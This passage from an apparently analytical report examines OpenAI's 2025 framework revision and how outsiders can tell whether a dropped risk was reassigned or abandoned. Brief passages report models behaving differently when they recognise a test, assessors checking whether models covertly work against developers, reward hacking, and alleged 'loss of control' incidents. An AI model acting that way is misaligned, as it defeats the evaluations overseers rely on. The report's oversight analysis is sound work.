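A developer could meet all three conditions and still fail to protect people later. For example, a company might move fraud to a team of forty investigators, publish a good reason that it also applies to its other risks, and promise to reconsider if losses linked to its models pass $1 billion. Two years later, the policy could still be on its website even though the company has moved most of the investigators to other work and nobody has estimated the losses.

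The original decision was legitimate, and nobody lied in making it. But the company still appears to offer a protection that has ended, which is abandonment. Abandonment can therefore follow a legitimate move without anyone deciding on it.

Zhu draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster to explain why companies' accounts of their revisions leave things out. Vaughan described how specialisation can leave no part of an organisation able to see how far the whole has drifted from its standards. A risk that has moved between teams seems especially exposed to this problem, because the framework team is no longer responsible for it and the team that received it may not know what the old commitment required.

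Companies also neglect commitments that stay in their frameworks. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored the beta's promises to have outsiders audit its scorecards and to test models fine-tuned for misuse. Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" to avoid publishing safety evaluations of powerful models. Goldman and Kahn cited GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report the same week as version 2, saying it was not a frontier model. A fair comparison is therefore between what a company did under the old commitment and what it does under the new policy, not between the two documents.

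However, neglect of a risk is easier to notice when the risk is in a framework. If OpenAI promises a test result with every major model and publishes none, anyone can see that it is missing. But if an investigations team shrinks from forty people to six, the company may publish fewer reports, and outsiders might conclude that there was less fraud to find.

The three conditions are therefore enough to justify a decision when a developer makes it, but not to show that the protection continues. To show that, the developer must meet a fourth condition by committing to something regular and public whose absence people would notice. For fraud, it could publish an annual estimate of losses and the number of investigators who worked on it. The number of investigators matters because a low estimate could result from either little fraud or little searching.

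A developer's motives matter less than its critics sometimes suggest. Oren Etzioni, for example, wondered whether OpenAI removed persuasion simply to chase revenue, but a move made for purely commercial reasons could still be legitimate if the new policy protected people just as well. A well-meaning company could also let a good policy decay. A company that neglects the risk after moving it should restore the protection or announce that it has ended, whatever its motives.

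## How can an outside reader tell scoping from abandonment?

An outside reader can learn a lot about a risk removed from a company's framework by spending a few hours with the public documents on the day of the change and looking again about a year later. The example here is OpenAI's April 2025 revision, but the method should work for any developer that publishes both the old and new versions of its framework.

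### Following a commitment from one version to the next

An outside reader can start by saving copies of both versions, because a company can replace a file without changing its web address. METR's list of published company policies is a good place to look for older versions.

Comparing the headings of the old and new frameworks shows that persuasion is gone, but it misses smaller changes, because companies often make promises in the middle of a paragraph about something else. It is better to mark every sentence in the old version where the company says it will do something, then look for each promise in the new one.

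When OpenAI described how it would run its tests, it promised to include fine-tuned models. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the promise to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". A word search can easily miss what happened to this promise, because version 2 spells "finetuning" as one word in the two relevant passages. A search for the hyphenated spelling finds only a footnote and a table entry.

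The next step is to check what the change log leaves out. OpenAI was fairly candid in places. For example, it wrote that it was giving safety drills a lower priority because it preferred to attack its own safeguards continuously. But it left out at least three reductions: to the promise about fine-tuned models, to the process for finding dangers that nobody had yet identified, and to the promise that independent outsiders would audit the test results. In version 2, OpenAI works with outside testers only if it decides that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible".

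An omission suggests where to read most carefully, but it does not prove that a company was hiding something. Its staff may have thought the change was minor.

An outside reader can then check the policy that is supposed to take over the risk, in both the edition the company linked to and the newest one, because the company may have changed it. The reader can look for a test, someone responsible for the risk, and a required response to a bad test result, since a policy can discuss a risk at length without any of these.

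A reader can then search the system cards of later models for the old tests, which in this case were ChangeMyView, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. If the names have gone, the reader can check whether another test measures the same thing, though similar wording can be misleading. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gave examples of tests from the GPT-6.2 system cards. One, on "misleading users", checks whether a model hides obstacles that prevented it from finishing a task, and another checks whether it follows the Model Spec. Neither would measure how easily the model could change a voter's mind.

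Finally, an outside reader can check for a review after a year. In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the framework, and potentially update it, at least once a year, which made April 2026 a natural date to look. But OpenAI didn't have to announce a review that changed nothing, so an outsider who sees no announcement can't tell whether a review took place.

### Five questions to ask

A reader who has done this can ask five questions about each change:

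- Did the developer announce it?
- Did the developer give a reason specific enough to check?
- Does the receiving policy name tests, an owner and consequences?
- Did the developer say what would bring the risk back?
- Has the developer published anything about the risk since?

This list is new to this report and is not an established test. It restates the conditions for a legitimate move as things outsiders can see. The question about announcements comes from the definition of abandonment, which involves still appearing to keep the commitment. The question about reasons rests on the argument that a company should apply the same reason to all its risks, and nobody can check whether it does if the reason is vague. The last question rests on the argument that outsiders rarely notice neglect unless something they expected doesn't appear.

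Someone could reasonably think that a company owes the public good protection but no explanations, and that person would care much less about the first two questions.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades companies on their openness item by item. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires training data, even though OpenAI had described its sources in general terms, such as public information and data from partners. It helps to read safety frameworks just as strictly, giving a statement credit if it is precise enough that a reader could find out it was false.

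### The questions applied to three changes

| Question | When a reader could check | Persuasion | Nuclear and radiological risk | Testing of fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI announce the change? | April 2025 | Yes, in the announcement, the framework and the change log | Yes, in the framework and the change log | No |
| Did it give a specific reason? | April 2025 | Partly; persuasion "did not fit the criteria", but OpenAI did not say which one | Yes; the key information is classified and the materials are hard to get | No |
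| Does the receiving policy name tests, an owner and consequences? | April 2025 | Partly; investigators can ban accounts, but no policy required a test of persuasive ability | Partly; OpenAI committed to develop tests, and the Safety Advisory Group receives reviews | There is no receiving policy; OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses |
| Did it say what would bring the risk or test back? | April 2025 | Only a general promise to review the Tracked Categories | Partly; regular reviews, but no test result that would trigger a return | Partly; OpenAI may test again if it releases a model's weights or lets customers fine-tune it |
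| Has it published anything since? | Late 2026 | Yes, on misuse, emotional reliance and Model Spec compliance, but no tier for manipulation | A passage in the Frontier Governance Framework, but no tier for nuclear weapons | An acknowledgement that attackers could fine-tune its open models |

At the time, the nuclear change looked most like scoping. OpenAI announced it, gave reasons specific enough for an expert to dispute, and assigned the risk to a group that would review it. The fine-tuning change looked least like scoping, because OpenAI neither announced nor explained it. The persuasion change was in between. OpenAI announced it the most prominently of the three, but gave a vague reason and no test to replace the old ones.

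By late 2026, the nuclear change looks a little weaker as an example of scoping. In the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI explained its approach to nuclear risk in nearly the same sentences it had used thirteen months earlier, and said again that it would keep developing threat models. None of the framework's three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats mentions a nuclear or radiological weapon. The work may be secret, and secrecy was part of OpenAI's reason for moving the risk, but a reader returning after a year would find little sign of progress in the framework.

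For persuasion, the later evidence is mixed. OpenAI has published more on misuse and emotional reliance than it had by April 2025, and European rules have led it to put manipulation back on its list of risks. But its method for assessing manipulation was still at an early stage in May 2026.

The fine-tuning change is the most interesting of the three because the later evidence is mostly about what happened before it. If Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI ignored the promise while it was still in the beta framework, the company abandoned the commitment before April 2025 while still appearing to keep it. Version 2 would then have removed a misleading promise. Stein-Perlman called the new wording on outside audits "weaker but more honest", and the same could be said of this change. Steven Adler's complaint that OpenAI made it quietly would still be fair.

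The gap matters less for OpenAI's open models, whose weights anyone can download, because version 2 still mentions fine-tuning for those. OpenAI acknowledged in a document on these models that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals or "directly optimize for harm".

### Where public documents run out

OpenAI may have tested every model since April 2025 for persuasion and kept the results private. Under version 2, employees, unlike the public, can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. But the group no longer rates persuasion, so the summary does not have to mention it.

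The Frontier Governance Framework contains another promise that outsiders can't check. OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For manipulation, such a record could come very close to a stated trigger for bringing the risk back. For example, it might name a level of persuasiveness at which monitoring after release would no longer be enough. OpenAI does not promise to publish these records, and it may not have written one for manipulation.

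Some promises are also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. OpenAI said it would "continue to study" the persuasive abilities of its models. One researcher working on this for a month each year would meet that promise as fully as a department of fifty.

If OpenAI publishes nothing about a risk, an outside reader often can't tell scoping from abandonment. OpenAI promised to share summaries of its nuclear research "where feasible". If it publishes none, the research may have stopped, or the government may have asked OpenAI not to discuss it. The absence of a scandal over persuasion is also weak evidence that OpenAI still manages that risk, because people who are successfully manipulated may not realize it.

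Even published results can mislead, because a model may recognise that it is in a test. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reason about what a test is meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so these tests made them look worse than they were. A test could also make a model look better than it is. Still, the models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use, so the results remain useful for comparing models.

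### What would change the verdict

One new document could change how any of the three cases looks.

The strongest evidence of scoping would be the analysis behind the April 2025 decision, if it explained which criterion persuasion failed and why. Dated results showing that OpenAI had kept testing new models for persuasion before release would also help. The case for abandonment would be much stronger if records showed that a model was close to a High rating when OpenAI removed the category, or if the EU's AI Office found that OpenAI had run no manipulation tests.

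Lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because the case is about models getting out of control, any documents released in it may contain little about persuasion.

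For nuclear risk, a published summary or a named government partner would support the view that OpenAI was scoping the risk rather than abandoning it. Evidence that the Safety Advisory Group had never received a review would undermine that view.

An experiment could settle most of the question about fine-tuning. Testers could prepare two versions of one model, one that almost never refuses and one fine-tuned for a particular misuse, and run the same tests on both. If the scores were similar, OpenAI lost little by dropping its promise. If only the fine-tuned version reached High, the method in version 2 of the framework would be missing the kind of danger it is meant to find.

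### Who does the checking

METR collects frontier safety frameworks and compares what they have in common, and AGORA archives and summarises them. These collections make it much easier to find old versions, but neither is designed for judging whether a particular change was justified.

Scorecards usually assess the framework in force at the time. Stelling and colleagues, for example, scored frameworks against a list of good practices. Such a scorecard can treat a company that removed a risk the same as one that never included it, unless a criterion covers earlier versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* proposes a criterion closer to what is needed, under which a company must justify leaving a risk out. OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion would probably score poorly on it.

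Zhu's comparison of successive framework versions records removals, but its total of weakened, removed or relocated commitments doesn't distinguish a risk that moved to a good policy from one that disappeared. Telling them apart requires reading the policy that is supposed to cover the risk now, which takes longer than comparing two frameworks.

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned outside tests before release, from whom, and on which kinds of risk. OpenAI replied that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs "for key risks" (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). It said the testers of o3 had received early versions of the model as well as the final release candidates. A survey could also include questions about which risks a company has stopped testing for and who is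 now responsible for them. The company's answer might be vague, but it would be on the record.

Individuals such as Adler and Stein-Perlman did some of the closest reading of the April 2025 revision, and both noticed the change to fine-tuned testing. This kind of scrutiny is fragile because it depends on a few people having the time and knowing the old version well.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including a principle that gives the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations.

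The terms of the four agreements vary a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of all four.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
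| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that staff can find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; the two sides are still discussing a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring |
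| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026; no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs |

None of the four is assigned to assess persuasion, but their work extends beyond the Tracked Categories. Transluce's work comes closest to a risk that OpenAI moved out of the framework. Transluce will review tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. It could therefore find out whether OpenAI would notice a model manipulating its user, which the Model Spec forbids.

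Transluce's alignment review does not mention influence operations or fraud, which makes sense because alignment is about whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that writes a very persuasive general speech for a propagandist is doing what the user asked, so it could pass every alignment test.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI brought them in voluntarily. His main objection was that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary function. That function also matters most for a risk that is now handled outside the framework. An assessor doing this could ask who now works on persuasion, what they have tested and when they last reported to anyone.

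Critics also doubt that the assessors will see enough. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual assessors and choose which staff they speak to. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are not neutral, since OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information with outside researchers, but they had seen such a collaboration from the inside.

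The agreements should still help outside readers because they let Transluce and Apollo disclose refusals by OpenAI. Transluce will publish which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

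OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If this covers the manipulation tests, Transluce may be able to say whether a bad result can stop a release, which is unclear from public documents on the Model Spec.

The method Apollo Research proposed in September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would suit persuasion well. Assessors take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo designed this for the risk that models secretly subvert their developers, but a company also makes a claim when it says that another policy will handle a risk. OpenAI could claim that its investigators would catch a large covert campaign within a certain number of days, and assessors could run a harmless imitation of one to test that claim. OpenAI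 already lists a similar exercise among the ways to check safeguards for its Tracked Categories, in which testers see whether they can create a certain number of accounts without detection.
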